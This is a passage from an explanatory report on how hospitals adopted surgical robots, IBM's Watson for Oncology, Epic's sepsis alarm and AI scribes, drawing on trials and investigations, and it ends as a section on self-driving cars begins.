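The Army never used DARPA's first robot vehicle, but American hospitals bought hundreds of surgical robots. Intuitive Surgical, a Californian company, began selling its da Vinci system in 2000. The surgeon sits at a console near the operating table, watches a three-dimensional picture from a camera inside the patient, and moves hand controls. Mechanical arms at the table repeat those movements with small instruments. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, explains in *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems* that the device is "not actually a robot", because it needs direct human control. It is also not AI, unlike the prediction software that hospitals bought later, because it does only what the surgeon commands through the hand controls.

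Surgeons could operate through small cuts long before they had robots. In ordinary laparoscopy, they inflate the abdomen with carbon dioxide and work with long, stiff instruments. One Texas surgeon compared this to picking at tissue with chopsticks. The da Vinci robot's instruments bend at the tip. Doctors call both methods minimally invasive, and their promise was less pain, less bleeding and a quicker return home than with open surgery, which uses one large cut.

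A surgical robot cost about $2 million, and robotic operations cost hospitals 13% more on average than ordinary laparoscopy. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, paid the same for both. Horn, Sacarny and Zhou (2021), in *Technology Adoption and Market Allocation*, describe the evidence that the robot improved results in prostate cancer as "essentially nonexistent". Even so, more than half of the American hospitals that treat cancer patients had acquired one by 2015.

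### Which hospitals bought robots

*Teaching hospitals and the disconnect between technology adoption and comparative effectiveness research* reports that 45.5% of major teaching hospitals acquired a surgical robot in the early years, compared with 8.0% of non-teaching hospitals. Teaching hospitals were also the best able to test the robots, but by 2008 researchers had published only 24 studies comparing robotic prostate removal with older methods, and only ten of those had more than a minimal chance of detecting a difference.

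Other hospitals seem to have bought robots in response to their rivals. Barbash, Friedman and colleagues (2014), in *Factors associated with adoption of robotic surgical technology in US hospitals*, studied hospitals that removed prostates between 2005 and 2009. A hospital was more likely to buy a robot if a larger share of the other hospitals in its area already had one (p = 0.012).

In *Are hospitals “keeping up with the Joneses”?*, Li, Gail and colleagues studied 554 hospitals in seven states, 134 of which had acquired a surgical robot by the end of 2008. After adjusting for size, teaching status, surgical volume and urban location, a hospital's odds of buying a robot were 1.71 times as high if the nearest hospital already had one. For a hospital that would otherwise have had a 20% chance of buying, that means a chance of about 30%. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range for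 the odds ratio from 1.07 to 2.72.

The largest of these studies, *Effect of regional hospital competition and hospital financial status* (Wright, Tergas and colleagues), covered 221,637 patients at 1,370 hospitals in 2010 and 2011. It measured competition by adding up the squares of the hospitals' market shares, so a lower score means more competition. Patients having their prostate removed were 2.64 times as likely to have robotic surgery in the most competitive markets as in uncompetitive ones, and patients having a hysterectomy (removal of the womb) were 5.30 times as likely. The link disappeared among hospitals that already performed robotic surgery, so competition seems to affect whether a hospital buys a robot but to have little effect on how often its surgeons use it.

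None of these studies was an experiment. Neighbouring hospitals share a local economy and often the same surgeons, so they may buy at about the same time for reasons other than rivalry. *Hospital robotic use for colorectal cancer care*, a study of 159 Florida hospitals from 2013 to 2015, found no association between competition and robotic surgery. That fits Wright's result if most of the competitive buying was over by then, but it could also mean the effect varies by place and operation.

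### What a hospital gains from owning one

A hospital might copy its neighbour because it takes the purchase as a sign that the robot works (imitation under uncertainty). It might also fear losing patients, with good reason. Horn and colleagues used Medicare records from 2,261 hospitals between 1998 and 2015 to compare changes in patient numbers at hospitals that bought a robot with changes over the same years at hospitals that had not. Buying a robot roughly doubled the number of prostate removals, adding about 7.6 Medicare patients a year at the average hospital. Patient numbers at the two groups had followed similar trends before the purchases, which suggests that the robot caused the difference.

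They then repeated the calculation for whole regions. If every hospital in a region bought a robot, the region's prostate removals would rise by about 40%, much less than the doubling at a single hospital. Much of a buyer's gain therefore came from neighbouring hospitals. A hospital without a robot could lose patients even if its surgeons were just as good.

Patients can see which hospital has the newer machine more easily than they can compare surgeons. Horn and colleagues suggest that hospitals may have bought robots purely as a signal to patients. A robot could pay for itself this way because Medicare pays roughly the average cost of an operation, and treating one more patient costs less than that once the operating theatre and the robot are in place. The additional patients were mostly younger and healthier than the existing ones, so hospitals were not simply operating on people too frail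 to benefit. The records could not show how many had slow-growing cancers that doctors might have left untreated.

Hospitals also advertised robotic surgery. Managed Care's *Hospitals are hyping better outcomes with the robot* describes a 311-bed health system in small Ohio cities whose website presented it as its region's only provider of robotic surgery. In 2012 Josh Mirkin and colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* that 42% of the websites they found promoting robotic prostate removal mentioned no risks. Most of the sites belonged to hospitals and doctors, whom patients may trust more than a manufacturer.

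The same pattern has since appeared in Japan. According to *Robotic Surgical System Adoption and Radical Prostatectomy Volume in Japan*, the average number of prostate removals a year rose from 33.9 to 56.8 at hospitals that bought a robot between 2016 and 2023, and from 34.4 to 39.3 at hospitals that never bought one.

### Who decided that a surgeon was ready

The FDA expects manufacturers to provide training, but it does not supervise or accredit surgeons' training. *Expanding Robotic-Assisted Surgery in Gynecology* notes that each hospital may set its own criteria for who may use the robot. A hospital that had spent $2 million on a robot and needed enough patients to keep it in use therefore also judged whether its surgeons were ready to operate with it.

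In 2008 a urologist in Washington State with long experience of open surgery performed his first unsupervised robotic prostate removal after only two supervised ones. The patient, Fred Taylor, was much heavier than the robot's manufacturer, Intuitive, advised for a surgeon's early cases. Taylor suffered serious complications and died four years later. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017) the state's supreme court ruled that the company had a duty to warn the hospital, as well as the surgeon, of the device's dangers. The FDA has since made training a condition of sale for at least one newer device, a miniature surgical robot. Its 2024 decision, reproduced in Innolitics' *MIRA Surgical System*, lets the manufacturer supply only hospitals that run its training programme.

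### The cervical cancer trial

Surgeons treat early cervical cancer with a radical hysterectomy, which removes the womb, the cervix and the tissue around them. From the 1990s they increasingly used minimally invasive methods, first laparoscopy and later robots. Their evidence came mostly from the records of past patients, which showed no difference in survival between these methods and open surgery. But surgeons had chosen the method for each patient, and they may have chosen open surgery for the more difficult cancers. Trials in endometrial cancer, which starts in the lining of the womb, had also found minimally invasive surgery as safe as open surgery, and many surgeons assumed the same was true for cervical cancer.

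Pedro Ramirez, who directed minimally invasive surgical research at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, led the Laparoscopic Approach to Cervical Cancer (LACC) trial, which opened in 2008 at 33 centres around the world. He expected to show that minimally invasive and open radical hysterectomy were equivalent. The trial randomly assigned 319 women to minimally invasive surgery and 312 to open surgery (Ramirez, Frumovitz and colleagues, 2018, *Minimally invasive versus abdominal radical hysterectomy for cervical cancer*). Its main measure was disease-free survival, the share of women alive without a recurrence, after 4.5 years. The researchers would accept minimally invasive surgery as no worse if they could rule out a disease-free survival rate 7.2 percentage points or more below that of open surgery.

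| Outcome | Minimally invasive | Open |
|---|---|---|
| Disease-free survival at 3 years | 91.2% | 97.1% |
| Disease-free survival at 4.5 years | 86.0% | 96.5% |
| Overall survival at 3 years | 93.8% | 99.0% |

The deficit at 4.5 years was 10.6 points, with a plausible range from 4.7 to 16.4, so the trial not only failed to prove equivalence but found minimally invasive surgery worse. About one woman in nine who had minimally invasive surgery suffered a recurrence that open surgery would have avoided. Nineteen women in the minimally invasive group died, compared with three in the open group. The trial's safety monitors had recommended stopping it in 2017, before it reached its planned 740 patients. Houston Methodist's *Pivotal Cervical Cancer Study Finds Open Surgery Superior to Minimally Invasive Techniques* reports that overall survival in the final analysis was 90.6% after minimally invasive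 surgery and 96.2% after open surgery.

Of the women assigned to minimally invasive surgery in the trial, 84.4% had ordinary laparoscopy and 15.6%, about 45 women, had robotic surgery. The trial is therefore strong evidence about minimally invasive surgery as a whole but weak evidence about robotic surgery alone. A second study, published the same day, is more relevant to robotic surgery in the United States. It followed 2,461 women who had surgery between 2010 and 2013, and about four in five of the minimally invasive operations used a robot. After four years, 9.1% of the women who had minimally invasive surgery had died, compared with 5.3% of those who had open surgery. The women were not randomly assigned, but the result is consistent with the trial's.

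Nobody has established the cause. Surgeons suspect that the instrument they pass through the cervix to move the womb, or the gas that inflates the abdomen, may spread cancer cells. A cervical tumour often lies exposed on the surface, whereas an endometrial tumour is usually enclosed inside the womb.

European societies for robotic and endoscopic surgery questioned the surgeons' skill. *The role of minimally invasive radical hysterectomy for cervical cancer* points out that surgeons qualified for the trial with records of ten operations and two videos, and that all the recurrences occurred at 14 of the 33 centres. The concentration of recurrences is weaker evidence of poor surgery than it seems. There were only 34, so chance alone would have left about a dozen centres without any, even if all had enrolled equal numbers, and small centres are even more likely to have none. If only the most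 skilled surgeons can use the method safely, that was also a reason to find this out before most surgeons adopted it.

### Why the evidence came so late

American law did not require anyone to run such a trial. A new drug needs trials before sale, but a company can sell many devices after showing that they are substantially equivalent to one already on the market, a process known as 510(k) clearance. Surgical robots go through this process in the same regulatory category as endoscopes, the viewing tubes that doctors have used for decades, according to MedDeviceGuide's *FDA Product Code NAY*. The FDA's reviews generally compared complications within 30 days with those of other techniques, so they could not detect cancer that returned after three years.

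The FDA also does not regulate how doctors practise medicine, so once it had cleared the robot for hysterectomy, surgeons could use the robot to treat cervical cancer. Hospitals had no duty to compare results, and a trial might have taken away a selling point. Meanwhile, researchers and surgeons measured outcomes that minimally invasive surgery was supposed to improve, such as blood loss and days in hospital.

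Even researchers willing to compare the two kinds of surgery needed years to do it, partly because only about 1,500 to 1,700 American women have a radical hysterectomy for cervical cancer each year. Ramirez told The Cancer Letter, in *Minimally invasive surgery lowers survival in cervical cancer, new studies show* (2018), that some patients refused to join in case they were assigned to open surgery, because the doctors who referred them had said that minimally invasive surgery was better. A treatment becomes harder to test as more people come to believe, without evidence from a trial, that it is better.

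Scrutiny eventually came from people who favoured the method. MD Anderson's *Minimally invasive surgery associated with worse survival for women with cervical cancer* (2018) states that the hospital paid for part of the trial and Medtronic, which makes laparoscopic instruments, paid for the rest. The trial protected patients by having monitors who reviewed the results as they came in and could recommend stopping.

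### The warning and the change in practice

In *Caution When Using Robotically-Assisted Surgical Devices in Women's Health including Mastectomy* (February 2019), the FDA warned that the safety and effectiveness of robots had not been established for mastectomy (breast removal) or for preventing or treating cancer. It added that limited evidence linked them to poorer long-term survival in some women's cancers, but it did not ban their use. Intuitive replied that surgeons had found the warning confusing, and the FDA later clarified that it had cleared robots, on the basis of 30-day results, for several operations that cancer patients commonly have. In *Caution with Robotically-Assisted Surgical Devices in Mastectomy* (2021), the agency reported allegations that researchers were running robotic mastectomy studies without the required approval, and told them that such studies must track recurrence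 and survival.

Surgeons acted faster than the regulator. MD Anderson stopped offering minimally invasive radical hysterectomy, and American guidelines changed to recommend open surgery. *Controversies and Advances in the Personalized Surgical Treatment of Cervical Cancer* cites a study of several hospitals in which the share of radical hysterectomies done with minimally invasive surgery fell from 65% to 30%. Five years after the guidelines changed, Ramirez said he was still seeing women whose cancer had spread after doctors told them minimally invasive surgery was the better choice.

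### Robots in other operations

Robots have done well elsewhere, so a general verdict against them would be wrong. STITCHES's *Robotic pancreatoduodenectomy is as safe as open surgery and speeds recovery* (2026) summarises a pooled analysis of four randomised trials, covering 745 patients who had a major operation on the pancreas. Major complications affected 34% of patients after robotic surgery and 32% after open surgery, and those who had robotic surgery recovered about two days sooner. All 25 hospitals performed many such operations, so the result does not extend to a small hospital that has just bought a robot.

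In a Korean trial of 295 people with rectal cancer, about 92% were alive after five years whether surgeons used a robot or ordinary laparoscopy, according to STITCHES's *Robot matches laparoscopy for rectal cancer survival* (2026). In a larger Chinese trial, which reported in 2025, the cancer returned in or near the pelvis within three years in 1.6% of patients after robotic surgery and 4.0% after laparoscopy. *Robotic cholecystectomy benefits high-risk and higher-BMI patients but costs more* (Painter, 2026) describes a study of gallbladder removal by surgeons proficient in both methods. Patients in difficult cases had fewer serious complications with the robot, but leaner patients in easier cases had no better outcomes, and the robot cost more in all cases.

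Researchers are now testing the robot itself in cervical cancer surgery. In the RACC trial, hospitals across Europe randomly assigned 900 women to robotic or open surgery. The first results, in Karolinska Institutet's *Similar recovery after robot-assisted and open surgery for cervical cancer* (2026), cover recovery. During surgery, 5.7% of the robotic group and 10.0% of the open group had complications, but most of the difference was in less serious ones. About a third of each group had a complication within 30 days, and overall recovery was similar. The researchers are still following the patients to see whose cancer returns. The Intuitive Foundation, a charity that the manufacturer set up, paid for part of the trial. An American trial, which Leitao and Walker (2025) describe in *ROCC/GOG-3043*, is comparing disease-free survival three years after robotic or open surgery.

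## Watson for Oncology and the Epic sepsis alarm

In the 2010s, many hospitals adopted two AI products for doctors. IBM sold Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, under a brand that it promoted in television commercials with Bob Dylan and Serena Williams. The software company Epic added an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, to the patient records system that many hospitals already used, and few patients ever heard of it. Both products went on sale without an independent test, but sceptics challenged Watson sooner, the opposite of what we would expect if hype is what weakens scrutiny.

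### From a quiz show to cancer

In 2011 IBM's Watson computer system beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in front of 15 million viewers (IEEE Spectrum, *IBM’s Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday*). IBM soon turned to medicine. According to Vuori (2023), a business-school case study, senior managers and the media claimed that Watson would soon diagnose better than the best doctors.

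IBM needed a new business. By 2017 its revenue had fallen for 21 quarters in a row, and it valued the health care market at $200 billion, according to *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, Scientific American's reprint of a September 2017 investigation by the medical news site STAT. STAT's reporters interviewed dozens of doctors, IBM executives and AI experts.

To use Watson for Oncology, a nurse or doctor typed in a patient's details and clicked a button marked "Ask Watson". The program returned relevant journal articles and a list of treatments, with the top recommendation in green, alternatives in orange and treatments to avoid in red. One IBM sales representative said the program could find "even new approaches" to cancer.

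A couple of dozen doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York decided which treatment Watson for Oncology would recommend for each kind of patient. The program searched the medical literature only for articles to display beside their choice, and the articles did not always fit. Taewoo Kang, a South Korean breast cancer surgeon, sometimes entered a patient whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes. Watson recommended a drug that he normally used only after cancer had spread there, without being able to explain why, and supported the advice with a study of patients whose cancer had spread.

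STAT's reporters watched three Sloan Kettering specialists and five IBM engineers prepare Watson for Oncology to recommend treatments for bladder cancer. The group had to choose a treatment for patients whose cancer had survived six rounds of chemotherapy, and the specialists had little evidence to guide them. "You don't know if something should be in green without evidence," said Marisa Kollmeier, a radiation oncologist, referring to the color that marks recommended treatments. They chose one anyway because the program required an answer. In later sessions they would enter the records of real patients, but the program learned which treatment the hospital's doctors preferred and took no account of how long the patients lived.

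Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, called this "a very unapologetic bias". In his view, long experience at a leading hospital is the best guide where no trial exists, and doctors who seldom see a rare cancer should be able to draw on it. That is a reasonable case for selling Sloan Kettering's opinion, provided that buyers know the advice is Sloan Kettering's opinion.

### Why hospitals bought it

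Many buyers did not know where Watson's recommendations came from. A surgeon at Jupiter Medical Center in Florida told patients that Watson was like "a worldwide consultation". The chief executive of a New Jersey hospital group believed that its database showed how doctors around the world treated colon cancer and which treatments had worked best.

Hospitals paid between $200 and $1,000 per patient for Watson products. Uhn Lee, who ran the Watson programme at Gil Medical Center in South Korea, argued that AI would come to every field of medicine, so "why don't we just start early?" He took that future for granted and feared falling behind, though he had no particular rival in mind. He also saw practical benefits, since patients received a packet of treatment options and articles, and junior doctors could contradict their seniors by pointing to survival rates on the screen.

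The strongest case for the program came from Mongolia, where a hospital in the capital with no cancer specialists followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100% of the time. Its patients probably did better with treatment based on Sloan Kettering's preferences than with a generalist's guess, although nobody measured this. Its doctors were also the least able to recognise a bad recommendation.

IBM and its customers mostly offered evidence that Watson agreed with doctors. Doctors gave it past cases and counted how often it recommended the treatment they had chosen. Agreement reached 96% for certain cancers in some countries. At Manipal Hospitals in India, Watson matched a panel of 20 doctors in the vast majority of cases. At a hospital in Denmark, it matched local doctors in only about 33% of cases, and the hospital decided not to buy it. Leif Jensen, who directed the centre that included the hospital's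 cancer department, said Watson put too much weight on American studies.

Agreement with doctors is a weak test. A program that always agrees adds nothing to their decisions, and only a comparison of patient outcomes can show whether one that often disagrees is better or worse than they are. Some disagreements also had nonmedical causes. South Korean researchers found that national insurance did not cover the treatment Watson recommended most often for breast cancer.

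The Danish test stopped a purchase, but the hospital did not publish the results, so other buyers could not learn from them until reporters wrote about the test. Information cascades persist this way, because buyers see each other's purchases but not their doubts. The studies that did appear were all conference abstracts, and all but one had IBM staff among the authors or came from a paying customer.

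IBM ran no clinical trial. Andrew Norden, a former deputy health chief at the company, asked whether anyone had ever run a randomised trial of parachutes. His comparison works only where the benefit is obvious, and cancer specialists often disagree about the best treatment. A year later, the cervical cancer trial showed that a method most surgeons thought equally safe led to more deaths. Yoon Sup Choi, a South Korean investor who had written a book on medical AI, explained IBM's choice commercially, saying that hospitals were already buying the system, so a trial could do little for sales and might badly damage them.

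### The project at MD Anderson

MD Anderson, the hospital that led the cervical cancer trial, built a separate system with IBM called the Oncology Expert Advisor, which they announced in October 2013. It was supposed to read the records of leukaemia and lung cancer patients, advise on their care and match them with clinical trials.

MD Anderson, a University of Texas hospital, shelved its IBM Watson project in late 2016. A university audit put the cost at more than $62.1 million, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *MD Anderson may sever IBM Watson partnership*. The auditors found that the project's managers had skirted the university's purchasing rules, according to The Cancer Letter's *Audit* (2017). DataBahn's *MD Anderson IBM Watson* quotes their finding that the project "was not approved through established IT governance". According to a Forbes account of the audit, cited by Best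 Practice AI, the managers changed the target from one leukaemia to another and then to lung cancer, and never ran the pilots they had planned at two other hospitals.

Here a promise had created a protected space with so much funding that the project could bypass the hospital's own technical reviewers. The auditors checked contracts and payments but gave no opinion on whether the medical advice was sound.

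Lynda Chin, who led the project and left before it ended, told STAT that it had run into unforeseen problems. Medical records were full of abbreviations, errors and shorthand, and she said that getting a computer to understand them had proved much more difficult than people expected. Even 10,000 lung cancer patients were too few to show which subgroups respond to which drug. Her team also struggled with how to test the safety of a digital adviser. IBM said that her project was separate from Watson for Oncology, which Sloan Kettering's specialists had validated.

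### Who was sure of Watson

In July 2018, STAT reported on slides that the deputy chief health officer of IBM's health division had presented internally a year earlier. According to KFF Health News' *Supercomputer Watson Gave Erroneous And Unsafe Cancer Treatment Advice For Patients*, the slides recorded that IBM's own medical specialists and its customers had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". In one test case, a lung cancer patient was already bleeding severely, and Watson suggested a drug that can cause severe bleeding.

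According to the slides, the problem was how Watson had been trained. Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, STAT report finds* reports that IBM's engineers and Sloan Kettering's doctors had trained it on a few invented cases instead of real patients' records, and on the preferences of a few specialists. IBM, however, was telling customers that the recommendations drew on data from real patients and that 230 hospitals around the world used the product, according to Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018).

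These accounts fit the certainty trough, in which the people who rely on a technology are surer of it than its makers or its opponents. Those who built the program knew its limits. Mark Kris, Sloan Kettering's lead trainer, said people wanted to hear that Watson "always has the right answer", when it was more like a medical student. Deborah DiSanzo, who ran IBM's health division, said the amount of data removed any bias from relying on one hospital, though IBM later said she had meant Watson in general. The New Jersey chief executive, who was further from the work, thought the program contained the world's experience. Danish and Dutch specialists, who had no stake in the product, doubted it.

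Practising doctors with their own expertise soon began to doubt Watson, because they could compare each recommendation with what they would have done. At Jupiter, an oncologist found that Watson suggested the chemotherapy his team had already picked. According to the IBM slides, a doctor there complained that the hospital had bought the product for marketing and could not use it for most cases.

The slides also show that some executives knew about the faults while their company was promoting the product, so their public confidence may be poor evidence of what they believed. Brown and Michael found a similar gap between what scientists told investors and what they thought in the laboratory.

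IBM had spent about $4 billion on health data companies, according to Telehealth and Telecare Aware's *IBM Watson Health's stumble and possible fall*. In January 2022, after it stopped selling its cancer products, IBM agreed to sell much of Watson Health to the investment firm Francisco Partners for a little over $1 billion, according to press reports.

Despite the publicity, few U.S. hospitals bought Watson for Oncology, and STAT found two in 2017. The product's fame had attracted reporters, foreign researchers and doctors who wanted to see whether it lived up to the commercials.

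### An alarm inside the records system

Sepsis kills more than 350,000 people a year in the United States. Early antibiotics save lives, but the first signs, such as fever and a fast pulse, resemble those of many other conditions. Federal agencies judge hospitals on how well they handle sepsis. A program that spotted it hours before a doctor did would help patients and improve the hospital's ratings.

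Epic's sepsis model was a statistical formula that combined items from a patient's record into a score between 0 and 100. The software recalculated the score every 15 minutes and alerted staff when it was above a threshold the hospital chose. Epic had developed the model with data from 405,000 patient visits and told customers it was accurate.

Hospitals had several reasons to turn on Epic's sepsis model and few to hesitate. More than half of American hospitals and health systems already used Epic's software, and Epic did not charge for the model. Staff did not have to type in patients' details, whereas the nurse at Jupiter had to do so for Watson. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds* summarises another STAT investigation, which found that an "honor roll" programme launched in 2017 gave health systems up to $1 million for adopting predictive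 algorithms and making other upgrades. Epic answered that the programme was voluntary, and that hospitals had to run some sepsis model but could use another company's or their own.

Hundreds of hospitals adopted the alarm. Turning on a free feature in existing software is a much smaller decision than spending $2 million on a robot, and a hospital can do it without a board meeting, a press release or a budget to defend. Epic did make a promise, but to customers on an information sheet, where outsiders had no occasion to challenge it.

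### The test in Michigan

Karandeep Singh, a doctor and researcher at the University of Michigan, chaired a committee that oversaw machine learning in the university's hospitals. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*, the job made him curious about suppliers that disclosed little about how their tools worked. His hospital had licensed Epic's sepsis model, but no independent researcher had published a test of it.

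In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) examined 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted an alert whenever the model's score reached 6.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All stays | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

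The model missed 67% of sepsis cases, although it raised an alert in 18% of all hospital stays. Only about one alert in eight was correct, and in most of those cases doctors were already giving timely antibiotics. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who did not get timely antibiotics, so it raised 38 alerts for each patient it might have helped. Doctors and nurses who receive that many false alarms learn to ignore them.

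The Michigan researchers also calculated the area under the curve, a standard measure of how well a model separates two groups. Here, it is the chance that the model gave a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. A perfect model would get 1, and random guessing would get 0.5. Epic's information sheet listed 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

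In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh attributes the difference in accuracy to what each side counted as sepsis, and when. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which vary between hospitals and departments. It had also dated the start of sepsis to when a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. A model built this way learns to predict that doctors are about to recognise sepsis, which is of little use to them.

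The model used antibiotic orders as one of its inputs, so a patient whose doctor had already started treatment would get a higher score, and the model would seem to have done well. Another Michigan team tested how much the model depended on such clues by using only data from before patients had received treatment or tests for sepsis. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model then did no better than chance.

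### Epic's reply and its second model

In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich reports Epic's response to the 2021 study. The company called the researchers' set-up hypothetical and said they had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It said a threshold of 6 would suit a rapid response team that wanted to assess many patients, while a higher one would spare ordinary doctors and nurses false alarms. Epic added that the model would likely have found 183 patients doctors might otherwise have missed.

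The point about the 183 patients is fair, but the complaint about the threshold is weaker. Six was within Epic's recommended range, and Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* quotes Singh saying that his hospital did use it. A higher threshold would have missed even more than the 67% of cases missed at six. The area under the curve does not depend on the threshold, because it summarises the model's performance at every threshold.

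Epic also pointed to hospitals where deaths had fallen, including a 22% fall among sepsis patients at Prisma Health. Hospitals that install an alarm often improve their sepsis care in other ways at the same time, so such figures cannot show what the alarm contributed. Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues provided better evidence in a randomised trial of sepsis alerts, published in 2022, in the emergency department at MetroHealth in Cleveland. When doctors and pharmacists saw the alerts, patients received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for other patients. An unreliable alarm may still help if a hospital assigns someone to respond to it.

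In outside tests, the model's area under the curve ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. These hospitals also had the most need of an alarm.

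In 2022, within about sixteen months of the study, Epic accepted its critics' main points and released a new model. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reports that company documents advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it, and that Epic adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins.

Epic's second sepsis model is better than the first. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. The new model's area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old model on the same patients. This time the results were consistent with Epic's own estimate, which was 0.83 to 0.86.

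False alarms remain a problem. The researchers set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. Of the patients it flagged, 13% to 26% had sepsis. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that would begin within the next 12 hours.

The threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A hospital that copied another's setting could miss many cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts. In Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients fell ill before the model could give a reliable score, because it needs a blood count during the first hour. The study did not measure whether fewer patients died, and its definition of sepsis left out patients whom doctors never treated for infection.

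By August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, 731 hospitals were using the new model, but more than 100 organisations were still running the old one. Others had stopped using it. STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory* reports that the old model sent so many alerts that doctors ignored them or hospitals turned them off.

Both products lacked an independent trial, so hype cannot be the whole explanation for missing scrutiny. American law did not require either company to run one, and buyers relied on the sellers' figures. Once the products were in use, errors by Watson, the more famous of the two, were easier to detect, because a specialist can see that a cancer recommendation is odd. When a sepsis alarm fails to go off, staff have no sign of the error. The patient gets worse, a doctor eventually notices, and the record shows an ordinary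 case of late sepsis. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* notes that no central system requires a report when faulty AI affects a patient's care. A comparison of two products cannot prove that publicity helps expose errors.

### How many hospitals run their own tests

Since a model's accuracy depends so much on where it runs, each hospital needs to test it on its own patients (local validation). In *Current use and evaluation of artificial intelligence and predictive models in US hospitals* (2025), Paige Nong and colleagues examined a 2023 survey of 2,425 American hospitals. About 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested them for bias, meaning worse performance for some groups of patients. Hospitals with healthier finances and those that built their own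 models were more likely to test them.

The proportions have since risen. The federal health technology office found that in 2024 about four in five hospitals with predictive AI said they checked its accuracy, and about three in four said they checked it for bias. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* notes that the chief information officer, who is often responsible for the tools, typically fills in the survey. A hospital could give the same answer whether it had glanced at a month of alerts or repeated the Michigan study.

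Stanford HAI's *Flying Dark* describes a study of widely used hospital models, which found that suppliers' documentation mostly contained little information about whether anyone had tested the models for fairness, long-term reliability or usefulness.

### Software that writes the doctor's notes

Ambient scribes, the newest hospital AI, are spreading faster than the sepsis alarm did. They record a doctor's conversation with a patient and draft the medical note, which the doctor is supposed to check and sign. Doctors have a strong reason to want them, because many finish their notes at home in the evening.

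In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) analysed a survey of 2,203 hospitals that ran from April to October 2025. AI note-taking was the most common use of any kind, at 73% of hospitals. The share using generative AI, which produces new text, had risen from 32% to 77% in a year. Another 25% had planned in 2024 to adopt it, which would have brought the share to 57%. Hospitals adopted generative AI faster than they had adopted electronic records, which the federal government had paid them to install.

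Two of the first randomised trials appeared in late 2025, after the survey had closed. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Paul Lukac and colleagues assigned 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, to use one of two products or their usual method for two months. Doctors using Nabla spent about 9.5% less time on notes than the comparison group, while those using Microsoft's DAX Copilot saved no significant amount of time. Doctors reported occasional clinically significant errors in the drafts.

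Majid Afshar and colleagues ran the other trial, with 66 clinicians at the University of Wisconsin. The clinicians became less exhausted and saved about half an hour of paperwork a day. The benefit was larger than in Los Angeles, where the result depended on which product the doctors got. A hospital that chose a tool because neighbouring hospitals liked theirs could not assume the same gains.

Both trials were designed mainly to measure time and wellbeing, the benefits that sellers promise, and were too small to detect rare harm to patients. A wrong drug dose in a draft does no damage if the doctor corrects it before signing, but finding out how often tired doctors miss such errors at the end of a clinic would require a study that compares the signed notes with the recordings.

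## Self-driving cars: Uber, Cruise and Waymo

Doctors can correct an AI tool's mistake before they sign a note, but when a self-driving car makes a mistake on a public road, there may be only a second or two to correct it, and the person in danger may not know the car is being tested.

In the mid-2010s the companies building self-driving cars expected to finish them within a few years, but Google, Ford, Tesla and General Motors all missed the dates they set. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving project, said his team was committed to ensuring that his eleven-year-old son would not need a driving licence at sixteen. In 2016 Ford promised a car without a steering wheel for ride services by 2021, and Elon Musk promised that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. General Motors, which had bought the San Francisco start-up Cruise, planned a driverless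 taxi service for 2019.

In 2017 Intel estimated that the self-driving car industry might be worth $7 trillion by 2050, according to Phoenix New Times. ADOT, Arizona's transport department, wrote in 2016 that the cars could "virtually eliminate crashes", which were killing about 35,000 Americans a year.

Uber had the most to fear from coming second. Most of each fare went to the driver, so a rival with driverless cars could undercut it everywhere. Its chief executive, Travis Kalanick, called the technology existential for the company. Uber feared falling behind Google's self-driving project in particular, and in 2016 it bought a start-up founded by Anthony Levandowski, who had just left that project. The project became a separate company, Waymo, which sued Uber over stolen trade secrets and settled in February 2018 for shares worth about $245 million.

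### How Arizona won Uber's test cars

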